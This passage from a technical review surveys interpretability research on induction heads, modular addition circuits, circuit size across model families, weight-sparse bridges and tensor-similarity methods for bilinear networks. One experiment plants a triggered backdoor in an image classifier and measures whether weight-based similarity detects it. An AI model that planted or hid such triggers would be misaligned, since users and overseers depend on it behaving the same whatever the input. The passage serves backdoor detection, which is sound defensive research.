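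Olsson and colleagues asked whether these heads explain in-context learning, the tendency of language models to predict better further into a text. They measured in-context learning as the difference in loss between the 50th and the 500th token. Within the first few billion tokens of training, this difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 to about 0.4. Induction heads formed during the same period. One-layer models showed neither the rise nor the heads.

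The models' predictions changed as expected. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, they became better at completing the name "Dursley" when it recurred, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs".

To test for a causal link, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could do without the first step. They mixed each key with the key of the token before:

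k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1)

Each head learned its own α. One-layer models now showed the abrupt improvement, and two-layer models showed it sooner. The researchers also removed heads one at a time from trained models with up to six layers. In the models without MLPs, nearly all in-context learning came from induction heads.

The evidence for larger models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues examined six, ranging from 13 million to 13 billion parameters, but only two had more than a billion. They had 14 or 15 saved versions of each, compared with 200 for the small models, so they could not time the changes precisely. They also removed no heads from these models. A larger model has more heads to test and takes longer to run, so the compute needed to test them all grows as N^1.33 for N parameters, and a model 1,000 times larger needs about 10,000 times as much.

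| Claim | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Olsson and colleagues base their argument for the large models on continuity. Every model with more than one layer goes through the same change, forms induction heads and ends up with about the same 0.4 difference. They found that large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, before the measure begins, which may help explain why a model with 13 billion parameters doesn't score higher than a tiny one. They also concede that a large model could form other circuits from pairs of heads at the same moment, and that these might matter more than induction heads.

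Later work supports that worry. In 2025 Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt removed attention heads from 12 language models and measured how well the models could still learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. This ability depended mostly on heads that encode the task itself, rather than on induction heads, and more so in larger models. Many of these heads were induction heads earlier in training. The two papers measure different things, so both may be right, but the small-model result doesn't settle how large models learn from examples.

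Some heads in the 13-billion-parameter model do more than copy. One passes the induction test on random tokens and also attends from a word in a French or German sentence to the matching place in its English original. Another works with lines such as "blue pear: 3", where the number depends on whether the first word is a colour or a month and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. It puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that such heads match abstract features instead of exact tokens, but they couldn't reverse-engineer them, so it remains unclear whether these heads rely on a previous-token head. In GPT-2, they saw signs of a different mechanism, in which an earlier head looks up the position of the previous occurrence and the induction head attends to the position after it.

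The heads also tend to sit in relatively earlier layers in deeper models. In attention-only models, they form in the last layer. In models of five or six layers with MLPs, more of them form in the second-to-last layer, and in models of 24 and 40 layers, most form before the halfway point. This may be because deep models have later layers that can use what the heads retrieve. Olsson and colleagues guess that the translation head's output needs processing by later layers, because it often fails to raise the logit of the right word directly.

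The experiment with mixed keys may matter for newer models. The delta layers in Qwen3-Next pass their keys through a short convolution, which blends each key with those of the few tokens before it. Such a layer could perform induction without a separate previous-token head, in which case the behaviour would persist in a full-scale model without the two-head circuit.

### Previous-token heads across training runs

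Before comparing small models with large ones, it helps to know how much two training runs of the same model differ. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, took this approach with previous-token heads. He proposes five ways in which a claim about one model's circuit might hold in another:

- **Function:** components in both models do the same job.
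- **Development:** they appear at a similar point in training.
- **Position:** they sit at a similar depth.
- **Relations:** they interact with other components in the same way.
- **Configuration:** they occupy similar regions of the space of weights.

The report's grades of transfer measure how strong the evidence is, while Trott's list sorts claims by what they are about, so the two can be combined. For example, an intervention could show that two heads do the same job even though they are at different depths.

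Trott used nine training runs of each of four Pythia models, with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. At 16 points in training, he measured how much attention each head gave, on average, to the previous token in ten English stories. He then tracked the head that gave the most in each run.

Strong previous-token attention appeared after roughly 1,000 steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. A single curve fitted to all the runs explained 95% of the variation. Larger models developed previous-token heads slightly earlier and faster, and their strongest heads attended to the previous token more. The heads' position in the network varied much more than their timing, even between runs of one model. In the 14-million-parameter model, they usually appeared in layer 3 or 4, depending on the run.

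Trott measured only where heads attend, not how they affect the model's predictions, so his results concern development and position but not function. He cites induction heads as a promising case because they tend to sit at similar relative depths. But the paper he cites for this reports the shift from the last layer to the first half of the model, so relative depth seems a poor guide to finding them in a model of a different size.

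### Counting induction heads

Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, ran some of the ablations missing from the 2022 study, on models with up to 1 billion active parameters. Each 256-token test text contained a random pair of tokens, A B, somewhere in the middle and ended with A again. Xu counted a head as part of the induction circuit if it gave B at least 50 times the attention B would get from an even spread, or about 20% of the head's total attention. Xu then switched off all these heads together and compared the result with that of switching off random heads in the same layers.

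| Model | Heads in total | Induction heads | Correct before | Correct after | Random heads removed instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-style, 124M | 144 | 3 to 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 410M | 384 | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | Not reported |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE, 1B active of 7B | 256 | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

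(For the smallest model, the accuracies come from removing six heads that a different screen picked out, three of them induction heads.)

A handful of heads seems to be enough at each model size, and the number doesn't grow with the number of heads available. This is better evidence of a shared mechanism than the correlations were. The result for OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, suggests that the circuit also survives that change in architecture. Xu also found that, on ordinary web text, removing OLMoE's four heads lowered its accuracy on repeated tokens much more than removing random heads did.

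However, the models' low accuracies weaken this result. OLMo got only 20 of the 2,000 test texts right before the ablation and one after it. Removing random heads from OLMoE lowered its accuracy by 3.5 percentage points from a baseline of 4.8%, so most of the damage there may not be specific to the induction heads. In Pythia 1B, removing one random set of 11 heads raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%. The model evidently could do the task far better than its baseline suggests, but other heads interfered. A test with longer repeated sequences would give higher accuracies and measure each head's contribution more clearly.

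The number of heads also depends on the threshold. Pythia 1B needs 11 heads instead of three before its accuracy reaches zero, while two are nearly enough in OLMo.

Xu also tested the link between the two steps. Removing eight or nine previous-token heads reduced induction accuracy to zero in Pythia 1B and OLMo, and to 0.30% in OLMoE. The 2022 ablations could not have found this effect, because Olsson and colleagues held all attention patterns fixed while removing a head, so the induction heads kept attending to the right token. Xu's result suggests that models with a billion parameters have the two-step mechanism itself, not just the behaviour. But the previous-token test seems to lack its own control, because Xu lists the same control values for it as for the removal of the induction heads, which are in different layers.

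The specific heads often differ, even between training runs of the same model. Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times on children's stories that sometimes contained a code word to be recalled later. In one run, four heads in the first layer did the recalling, and removing them reduced accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing all 32 heads in the last two layers did little harm. In the other five runs, the heads Xu identified were in the last three layers, and a few of them occupied the same positions in more than one run. But in one of those five, removing the first-layer heads in the same four positions as in the first run also lowered accuracy, from 53% to 25%, about as much as removing the heads Xu had identified in that run. Researchers comparing a bilinear and a softmax transformer should therefore check whether their heads differ more than those of two softmax runs do.

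### Modular addition and its two algorithms

Addition allows a closer comparison because researchers have worked out a small model's algorithm for it in full mathematical detail. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda, Lawrence Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with softmax attention and a ReLU MLP to add numbers modulo 113, that is, to give the remainder when the sum is divided by 113. The model learned to represent each number a as angles, using cos(w_k a) and sin(w_k a), where w_k = 2πk/113 and k takes only five values: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

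Take 100 + 20, for which the answer is 7. With k = 14, each unit is a turn of 44.6 degrees, so 100 lies at 140.2 degrees on the circle (after full turns) and 20 at 172.0. Adding numbers then means adding angles, which gives 312.2 degrees, exactly where 7 lies. The network can get the cosine of the combined angle from the cosines and sines of the two separate ones:

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β = (−0.768)(−0.990) − (0.640)(0.138) ≈ 0.67

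The sine has a similar formula. Finally, the model gives each possible answer c a logit that is roughly a weighted sum of cos(w_k(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. For c = 7, every cosine equals 1, so with equal weights the total is 5. For c = 8, the cosines are 0.71, −0.37, −0.65, −0.69 and −0.97, and the total is about −2. A single slow frequency would separate the two answers much less well. With k = 1, for instance, 7 would score 1 and 8 would score 0.998.

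Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by editing the model. Removing any of the five frequencies made its predictions worse, while removing the other frequencies slightly improved them.

Another network can learn the same task differently. Ziqian Zhong, Ziming Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained similar one-layer models but fixed the attention so that both numbers always got equal weight. A head of this kind can only average the two points on the circle. In the example, the average lies at 156.1 degrees, half of 312.2, and the MLP has to double the angle. The average also lies closer to the centre of the circle than the original points do, at a distance of

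|cos((α − β)/2)|

which is 0.96 here. The trouble comes when the points are nearly opposite each other. For 0 + 4 with k = 14, they are 178 degrees apart, so their average is almost at the centre and its angle says very little. The network must then rely on its other frequencies. Its logits therefore depend on the difference between the two numbers as well as their sum, which lets researchers tell this "pizza" algorithm from the "clock" algorithm of the first model.

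Zhong and colleagues also varied the attention gradually between uniform and ordinary. The models switched quite sharply from one algorithm to the other, and some used a mixture of the two or a different algorithm. All of them could solve the task, so the change did not show up in their accuracy.

This study is the most relevant in this section to bilinear models because it changes the architecture and keeps size and data the same. The researchers altered only the attention, and the model learned a different algorithm. Removing softmax from attention is a larger change than the one they made. A bilinear MLP can also compute the products in the clock formula exactly, which a ReLU MLP can only approximate, so a bilinear layer trained on modular addition might learn the clock more easily.

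### How large language models add

Language models add ordinary numbers, written in decimal digits, and learned to do so from text. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, studied sums of two numbers below 100 in GPT-J (6 billion parameters), Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. They found that all three represent a number a roughly as a helix, with one part that grows in a straight line and several that go round in circles:

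a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

In 36 + 59, for example, 36 lies at 216 degrees on the circle with period 10, and 59 lies at 324. The angles add up to 540 degrees, which is equivalent to 180, the position of every number ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, the two numbers lie at 129.6 and 212.4 degrees, which add up to 342, the position of 95. Because 195 also lies there, the straight part helps tell the two apart.

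Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by replacing a number's activations with those of a fitted helix, which preserved most of the activations' effect on the answer. In GPT-J, the model they traced in most detail, a few attention heads bring the helices for the two numbers to the last token. MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into logits.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" doesn't determine how the MLPs compute the helix for a+b from the helices for a and b. It suggests that they use the same trigonometric products as the clock algorithm, but it doesn't isolate those products. The mechanism matters for transfer because gated and ungated MLPs differ in how they multiply. GPT-J and Pythia have no gates, whereas Llama has SwiGLU layers, which could compute the products more directly.

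Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues had described addition quite differently in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study mainly of Llama 3 8B. They found that about 1.5% of the hidden units in each MLP layer were enough for most of the model's arithmetic. They matched about 90% of the important units in the middle and late layers to simple rules. One unit might be active when the answer lies between 80 and 100, and another when it ends in 5. Each raises the logits of all the answers that fit its rule, and 95 gets the highest logit because it fits many of the active units' rules. Switching off the units whose rules applied to a particular sum did more harm than switching off other important units. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics" and conclude that the models use no single algorithm.

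The two accounts are more compatible than they sound. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the information that passes between layers, while Nikankin and colleagues describe what individual units do with it. A unit that is active when the answer ends in 5 has a period of 10, so it could take its input from the circle with that period. A unit for answers between 80 and 100 could use the linear component or the slowest circle. The two groups still disagree about whether the steps in between count as an algorithm. Rotating a number's position on the period-10 circle and checking whether the units change as their rules predict could settle part of this disagreement.

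In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey, Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar division of labour in a commercial model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They replaced the model's MLPs with cross-layer transcoders and drew attribution graphs, which trace how features contribute to one another and to the output. For 36 + 59, one path estimates the size of the sum and another computes its last digit, and together they give 95. The second path uses a feature that is active when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. This feature was also active in texts with no explicit sum, such as a table where the model had to infer the year of a journal volume. When the researchers asked the model how it had added the numbers, it described the method taught in school, carrying the one.

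The graph was tested by suppressing features, which changed the answer. But the features come from transcoders, so some intermediate steps in the graph may still be wrong.

Several parts of the one-layer model's algorithm therefore reappear in large models, but in a changed form.

| Part of the small model's algorithm | In large language models |
|---|---|
| Numbers as points on circles | Present in GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with support from interventions |
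| Five frequencies with no special meaning | Periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, which suit decimal numbers |
| Products of sines and cosines | Suspected, but nobody has isolated them |
| Several partial answers that add up in the logits | Present in all three accounts |
| No sense of a number's size, since 113 counts as 0 | A straight-line component, or a separate path that estimates size |

Without the small model, researchers would probably have taken longer to look for circles. But if they had expected the whole algorithm to carry over, they would have missed the estimate of size, which the small model's task did not require.

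### Localising circuits in larger models

An early attempt to analyse a circuit at scale had mixed results. In 2023, Tom Lieberum and colleagues at DeepMind studied how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers multiple-choice questions. They applied the standard methods without much trouble and found a small set of attention heads that move the letter of the right answer to the end of the prompt. They had less success explaining how these heads pick the letter. They found a feature that seemed to represent an item's place in the list, but it explained only part of the heads' behaviour when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) similarly describes the study as a success for the techniques and a partial one for understanding.

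*Architecture, Not Scale* questions the common assumption that circuits become more spread out as models grow. It compares three Pythia models, in which each attention head has its own keys and values, with three Qwen2.5 models, in which groups of heads share them to save memory. This sharing, called grouped-query attention, is common in full-scale models. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the 12 heads in each layer share two sets of keys and values.

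Venkatesh tested the models on three tasks: naming the recipient in sentences such as "When Ann and Tom left the shop, Tom gave the bag to", repeating random tokens, and recalling facts such as capital cities. Venkatesh then counted how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to cut the model's performance by 80%.

| Model | Recipient's name | Random tokens | Facts known to the whole family |
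|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | More than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Models differ much more between families than between sizes within a family. Venkatesh attributes this to attention heads sharing keys and values in some families, where damage to one shared set affects every head that uses it. If so, the many full-scale models that share keys and values may be easier to analyse than small models with ordinary attention. In the Qwen2.5 models, the same head was most important for recalling both easy and hard facts, whereas the Pythia circuits changed a lot. Pythia 6.9B needed 93 ablations on the easier facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four on the full set of facts it knew.

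The comparison can't isolate the cause, though, because the two families differ in training data, tokenizer and training method, as Venkatesh acknowledges. Qwen2.5 also has gated MLPs (SwiGLU) and Pythia doesn't, which would matter particularly for factual recall because earlier studies traced facts largely to MLPs. Part of the difference may come from what counts as one head. If an ablation removes one set of values, it disables the six or seven heads that share it in Qwen2.5 but only one head in Pythia.

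A single essential head isn't necessarily a circuit for the task. In the two larger Qwen2.5 models, the most important head for names and for facts is in the first attention layer. Damage there could disrupt the processing of any text, and the control ablations were in other layers, so they don't rule this out. Measuring the loss on unrelated text after removing the same head would show how specific the damage is. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the number of ablations needed for factual recall is one in the paper's results table but eight in the accompanying text.

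Venkatesh's and Xu's results show how much the number of heads attributed to a circuit depends on the test. Venkatesh found no measurable induction circuit in Pythia 160M, while Xu reduced the same model's accuracy from 4.7% to almost zero by removing two heads. Xu needed three heads for most of the effect in Pythia 1B, and Venkatesh needed 22 in the slightly larger Pythia 1.4B. One likely reason is that Xu measured how often the model ranked the right token first, so a token that slipped to second place counted as a miss. Venkatesh measured loss, which still reflects any probability left on the right token. A claim that a circuit is equally small in two models therefore means little unless both were measured with the same test.

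### Weight-sparse transformers and bridges

All these studies look for a small model's circuit in a large model that was trained independently. OpenAI has tried to build a connection between the two models during training. In *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues trained small transformers on computer code while forcing nearly all the weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then connected to few others, which made it hard for the model to spread a computation over thousands of parts.

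For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest set of units that could still do it when every other unit was fixed at its average activation. One task was to close a Python string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the sparse model, one MLP unit detects quotation marks and another distinguishes single from double. An attention head later copies the type to the end of the string. Removing these parts makes the model fail. On average, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models with the same loss. Gao drew on this work in his reply to the DeepMind team.

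The price is efficiency. Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense ones of equal ability, so nobody will build a full-scale model this way soon. The researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing dense model, with a pair of maps between the two at each layer, which they call bridges. One map turns the dense model's activations h into activations for the sparse model, and the other turns them back:

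h_sparse ≈ f(h_dense), h_dense ≈ g(h_sparse)

Training rewards accurate translation in both directions. It also rewards hybrid runs, which start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, for matching the dense model's predictions. A researcher can then change a unit in the sparse circuit, such as the one that represents the type of quotation mark, and send the change across the bridge. In early tests with small models, this altered the dense model's output in the expected way on a few tasks.

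A bridge makes the first two grades of transfer easier, because the sparse model has to work with the dense model's activations instead of arriving at its own. It doesn't guarantee the third, because the sparse model, like a transcoder, could learn to produce the right activations through a computation that the dense model doesn't use. Each circuit therefore still has to be tested by intervening on the dense model. A sparse model that had to match all of a full-scale model's behaviour would also be enormous, so Gao and colleagues suggest bridging only the behaviour that matters for a given task.

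The readable model in a bridge need not be sparse. One could train a tensor transformer with bridges to a SwiGLU model in the same way and derive a circuit from the tensor transformer's exact weights. One could then change that circuit, transfer the changes through the bridges, and test whether the SwiGLU model responds as predicted from the weights. As a control, one could replace the tensor transformer with a second SwiGLU model.

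## Can a whole network be analysed from its weights?

Deriving a circuit from a tensor transformer's weights requires following a computation through several layers, but the eigenvectors that Pearce and colleagues computed describe one layer at a time. A stack of bilinear layers is still a polynomial of the network's input, which could help. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* counts only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse this kind of structure directly.

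### One polynomial for the whole network

The output of a bilinear layer has degree two. A second bilinear layer multiplies these outputs together, so its output has degree four, and each further layer doubles the degree. Bilinear attention has degree five, so each attention layer multiplies the degree by five, and a tensor transformer layer (attention followed by an MLP) multiplies it by ten.

| Layers | Bilinear MLPs only | Bilinear attention only | Tensor transformer |
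|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
| 2 | 4 | 25 | 100 |
| 32 | 4.3 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 10³² |

Residual connections and biases add terms of lower degree but leave the maximum unchanged.

Such polynomials are too large to write out. With 512 dimensions, two bilinear layers already give 512⁴, or about 69 billion, coefficients for each output, although the layers hold only about 6 million weights if each has 2,048 hidden units. But some questions about the polynomial require much less than the full list of coefficients. Comparing two networks, for example, requires only the inner product of their tensors, which a researcher can compute one layer at a time.

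Take two networks, A and B, each a stack of bilinear layers. Let G be a matrix whose entry G_jk measures how much coordinate j of network A overlaps with coordinate k of network B, as functions of the input. At the input, G is the identity matrix. Each layer then updates it as follows, apart from a constant factor:

G ← D_A [(L_A G L_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G R_Bᵀ) + (L_A G R_Bᵀ) ⊙ (R_A G L_Bᵀ)] D_Bᵀ

The second product is there because swapping L and R doesn't change what a bilinear layer computes. After the last layer, the sum of G's diagonal entries is the inner product. A network with 32 layers needs 32 of these updates, and none of them requires storing the full tensor in memory.

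### Tensor similarity

Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues use this recursion to define tensor similarity, a version of cosine similarity for whole networks:

sim(A, B) = ⟨A|M|B⟩ / (‖A‖_M ‖B‖_M)

Here A and B are the networks' full tensors, and M is a matrix that determines which directions in weight space count. The result lies between −1 and 1. With a suitable M, it equals 1 exactly when one network's output is a positive multiple of the other's on every input.

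Suppose network A has one hidden unit with an L row of (1, 0) and an R row of (0, 1), and network B has these two rows swapped. Both compute x₁x₂. The cosine similarity of their weights is zero for both L and R, but the second product in the recursion accounts for the swap, so their tensor similarity is 1.

One choice of M also ties the measure to behaviour. If the inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the average product of the two networks' outputs equals the inner product of their weights. For single outputs of two bilinear layers with interaction matrices Q and P, this becomes

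E[(xᵀQx)(xᵀPx)] = 2 tr(QP) + tr(Q) tr(P)

where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. So a researcher can learn how far two layers agree over all Gaussian inputs without running either of them.

The guarantee is weaker for deep networks. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues account for swapped inputs only within each layer, because doing so across layers would destroy the structure that makes the recursion efficient. In a small example that is not from their paper, the first layer of network A computes x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, while the first layer of network B computes x₁x₃ and x₂x₄. In each network, the second layer multiplies the two results, so both output x₁x₂x₃x₄. But none of A's first-layer outputs overlaps with any of B's, so G is zero after the first layer and the similarity is 0. In a deep network, a score of 1 still means that the functions match, but a low score may only mean that the networks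 reach the same result by different intermediate steps. The score's sensitivity to those steps may be useful for comparing mechanisms.

### Four tests

Three of the four experiments used a single bilinear layer, where this problem doesn't arise. In the first, the layer learned addition modulo 113. Accuracy on the training pairs was perfect almost at once, but accuracy on held-out pairs jumped from chance to perfect much later, a delay known as grokking. Pairwise comparisons of the network's saved versions showed three blocks of similar versions: the initial network, one that had memorised its training data, and the final solution. The weights kept reorganising after the jump in accuracy, and the Fourier frequencies the network used for addition settled only near the end of training.

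The second experiment used photographs of house numbers. The network first learned the digits 0 to 4 and then the others one by one. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues then removed the 9s from the training data to make the network forget them, and later put them back. They compared only the slice of the tensor that produces the score for 9. After the removal, this slice resembled its versions from before the network was first trained on 9s, and after the 9s returned, it resembled the versions from when the network could recognise them.

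In a variation that matters more for transfer, a second network was trained from a different random start. Comparing the first network's checkpoints with the difference between the second network's weights' tensors before and after it learned the digit 9 showed the same pattern of forgetting and relearning. The measure can therefore detect a component learned in one training run when it appears in another, at least in one-layer networks of the same shape.

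In the third experiment, they planted a backdoor, a behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. They stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9s. The backdoor worked on 96% of stamped images, while test accuracy on clean images stayed at 81%. For each measure, they took the average similarity among checkpoints from the same side of the attack and subtracted the average similarity between checkpoints from opposite sides.

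| What they compared | Gap between before and after |
|---|---|
| Outputs on clean images | 0.09 |
| Weight matrices, by ordinary cosine similarity | 0.15 |
| Full tensors | 0.24 |
| Slices for the digit 9 | 0.43 |
| Outputs on stamped images | 0.62 |

Outputs on stamped images give the clearest signal, but only someone who already knows the trigger can use them. Using the tensor doesn't require knowing the trigger, but it does require a checkpoint from before the attack, which someone who downloads a finished model won't have. Fine-tuning on clean images for the same length of time would show how much of the 0.24 is ordinary drift.

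The last experiment is the only one on language. It used a two-layer model with bilinear attention and no MLPs, trained on about 4 billion tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. Of its 2.9 million parameters, 2.1 million are in the embedding and unembedding. Tensor similarity divided the model's 101 checkpoints into blocks with sharp transitions, whereas Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues report that existing measures separated only the earliest checkpoints from the rest. They don't identify what the model learned at each transition, so it is hard to say whether the blocks correspond to anything a researcher would care about.

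For comparison, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues also plotted how well the model's logits agree on Gaussian inputs. If the equality found for one layer held here, that measure would show the same blocks as tensor similarity. If it shows them less clearly, as the general description of the other measures suggests, the likely reason is that the recursion handles each layer separately. They write that the method "scales unchanged to deeper transformers". This is true of the computation, but two layers of attention are weak evidence that the results stay meaningful at greater depth.

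### Gaussian inputs and text

Tensor similarity averages over Gaussian inputs, which a language model never receives. At each position, the model trained on The Pile can receive only 4,096 different vectors, one for each token in its vocabulary.

High polynomial degrees make this worse because they give extreme inputs most of the weight. For an output of x⁴, which two bilinear layers can produce, inputs with absolute value above 2 contribute 91% of the average squared output, though they are less than 5% of a standard Gaussian sample. Two networks could agree on ordinary inputs and still get a low score because they differ on extreme ones.

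To test how much the input distribution matters, Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained one-layer bilinear networks to find the second-largest of four numbers, using nine different input distributions. Tensor similarity correlated with the similarity of actual outputs at above 0.9 for eight of them, including one in which most of the numbers were zero, as most features are in text. In the ninth, the fourth number was always −10, and the correlation fell to 0.61. That number was almost never the second-largest, so many weights had no effect on the result but still affected tensor similarity.

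Text may be closer to the exception. Most sequences of tokens never occur, and a trained model presumably has many weight combinations that would matter only for those. Counting those combinations fully helps in finding backdoors, because a trigger could be a string that no normal text contains, but it adds noise when testing whether two models handle negation in the same way. Starting the recursion from the covariance of the token embeddings instead of the identity matrix would favour directions that tokens use. But this does not account for which tokens follow which, and the more the reference depends on text, the less one can learn from the result about unfamiliar inputs.

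### Low-rank structure across layers

Measuring how similar networks are doesn't explain them. Dooms and colleagues tried to simplify a whole network by finding the hidden directions that matter to its final output. They trained stacks of bilinear layers without attention to classify the house numbers, and added a constant input to each layer so that the polynomial could also contain low-degree terms. Stacks of one to four layers were 1.5 to 2.2 percentage points less accurate than ReLU networks of the same depth.

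The algorithm first starts at the input and rotates each layer in turn so that its outputs are orthogonal. It then works back from the output and computes a matrix for each hidden layer that measures how strongly each direction affects the final result through all the later layers. The algorithm can then remove the eigenvectors of this matrix with the smallest eigenvalues.

In a three-layer network with 256 dimensions per layer, Dooms and colleagues could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. An ordinary singular value decomposition of each layer separately gave effective dimensions between 83 and 229, whereas the algorithm gave between 2 and 13. Directions that look important within a layer may hardly matter to later layers.

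The first two layers were also almost linear, with about 90% of their weight on products with the constant input. Dooms and colleagues could therefore trace the last layer's eigenvectors straight back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. But because the network did most of its nonlinear computation in a single layer, this result doesn't yet show that anyone can read a computation with several nonlinear steps.

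The algorithm also comes with a bound on the error from removing dimensions, but the bound becomes very strict as networks grow deeper. To guarantee a relative error of at most ε in the full tensor, the share of the squared norm removed at each layer may not exceed

ε² / (2^(L+1) − 1)

for L layers. For an error of 10%, this allows about 0.07% per layer with three layers and about one part in a trillion with 32. The condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so deep networks may tolerate much more. But Dooms and colleagues leave a bound on the loss itself to future work, and the guarantee is the main reason for preferring weights to data. Memory grows with the cube of the width, so going from 256 to 4,096 dimensions takes 4,096 times as much.

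### Gates, softmax and experts

None of this algebra works on a standard full-scale model, because Swish and softmax are not polynomials. Swish's power series converges only for gate values below π in absolute value, and trained models produce larger values. A polynomial fitted over a wider range would work better but would raise the degree of every layer.

Mixtures of experts cause a different problem. A router that picks six experts out of 256 has about 369 billion possible combinations in each layer. Riggs's view that routing does little harm is largely right for a single layer, because the layer adds the chosen experts' outputs together. If the experts were bilinear, a researcher could study 256 tensors and ignore the combinations.

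The choice of experts matters more across layers. Later layers multiply the outputs of earlier ones, so each sequence of choices gives a different polynomial, and a small change in the input can switch the model from one to another. In general, we can only find out which polynomial applies by running the model. Sharkey criticised ReLU layers for the same circularity, which routing reintroduces even if every expert is bilinear.

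### Does RMSNorm fit?

Riggs also claims that RMSNorm, unlike expert routing, can be written as a tensor network. This can't be literally true if the network must be a polynomial, because RMSNorm divides by a square root. A short calculation, not from Riggs, shows how far the claim holds.

Let B(x) be the output of a bilinear layer without biases, and let r be the root mean square of the stream x. Normalising the input divides it by r, so the output becomes B(x)/r², and the stream becomes

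x + B(x)/r² = (r²x + B(x)) / r²

Because r² is an average of squares, the numerator is a polynomial of degree three. The denominator changes only the length of the vector. The same step works for later MLP layers, so a stack of bilinear MLPs with RMSNorm is a ratio of polynomials whose numerator gives the direction of the output. The degree triples with each layer instead of doubling.

The polynomial with normalisation differs from the one without it. Suppose the stream and the layer's output both have size 1, and then the stream doubles. Without normalisation, the output quadruples, so the layer contributes 4 against the stream's 2. With RMSNorm, the output stays at 1. A researcher who leaves out normalisation therefore misjudges the size of a layer's contribution relative to the rest of the stream, by an amount that varies from token to token.

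The claim does not hold for bilinear attention. Each contribution contains the current token (i) twice and the earlier token (j) three times, so normalisation divides it by r_i² r_j³. The odd power leaves a square root that differs for each earlier token, so no common factor removes them all. A tensor transformer with RMSNorm before its attention layers is therefore neither a polynomial nor a ratio of polynomials.

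The published experiments avoid this difficulty. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues trained their bilinear-attention model without normalisation between layers. Just before the unembedding, the model divides the whole sequence by one number computed from the first token. Dooms and colleagues divided by an average over a batch of images, which became a constant after training. No one has shown that either solution works in a large language model, where normalisation keeps training stable.

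### Removing normalisation by fine-tuning

Another option is to train with normalisation and remove it afterwards. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, did this for GPT-2 Small by fine-tuning it on 500 million tokens. LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and then divides by their standard deviation. The subtraction is linear, so only the division is a problem.

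In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) extended the method to all four GPT-2 models, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced each token's standard deviation with a fixed average. Doing this everywhere at once ruined the model, so they went one layer at a time and fine-tuned after each step. They started with the inputs to the MLPs, then moved to the attention layers and finally the unembedding. They also added a term to the training loss to keep the model's vectors at similar sizes. As a control, they fine-tuned the same models on the same text, OpenWebText, with normalisation left in. The table gives the increase in loss over that control.

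| Model | OpenWebText | The Pile, filtered | The Pile, unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.067 | 0.065 | 0.034 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.025 | 0.063 | 0.083 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.014 | 0.009 | 0.127 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.025 | 0.017 | 127.8 |

The filtered version leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, such as control characters. The models therefore barely need normalisation on ordinary text. GPT-2 XL's median loss hardly changed, so the last figure comes from a tiny number of texts on which the model became extremely overconfident. But guarantees derived from weights are supposed to help with rare, strange inputs like these, and normalisation seems to have been protecting the model on them.

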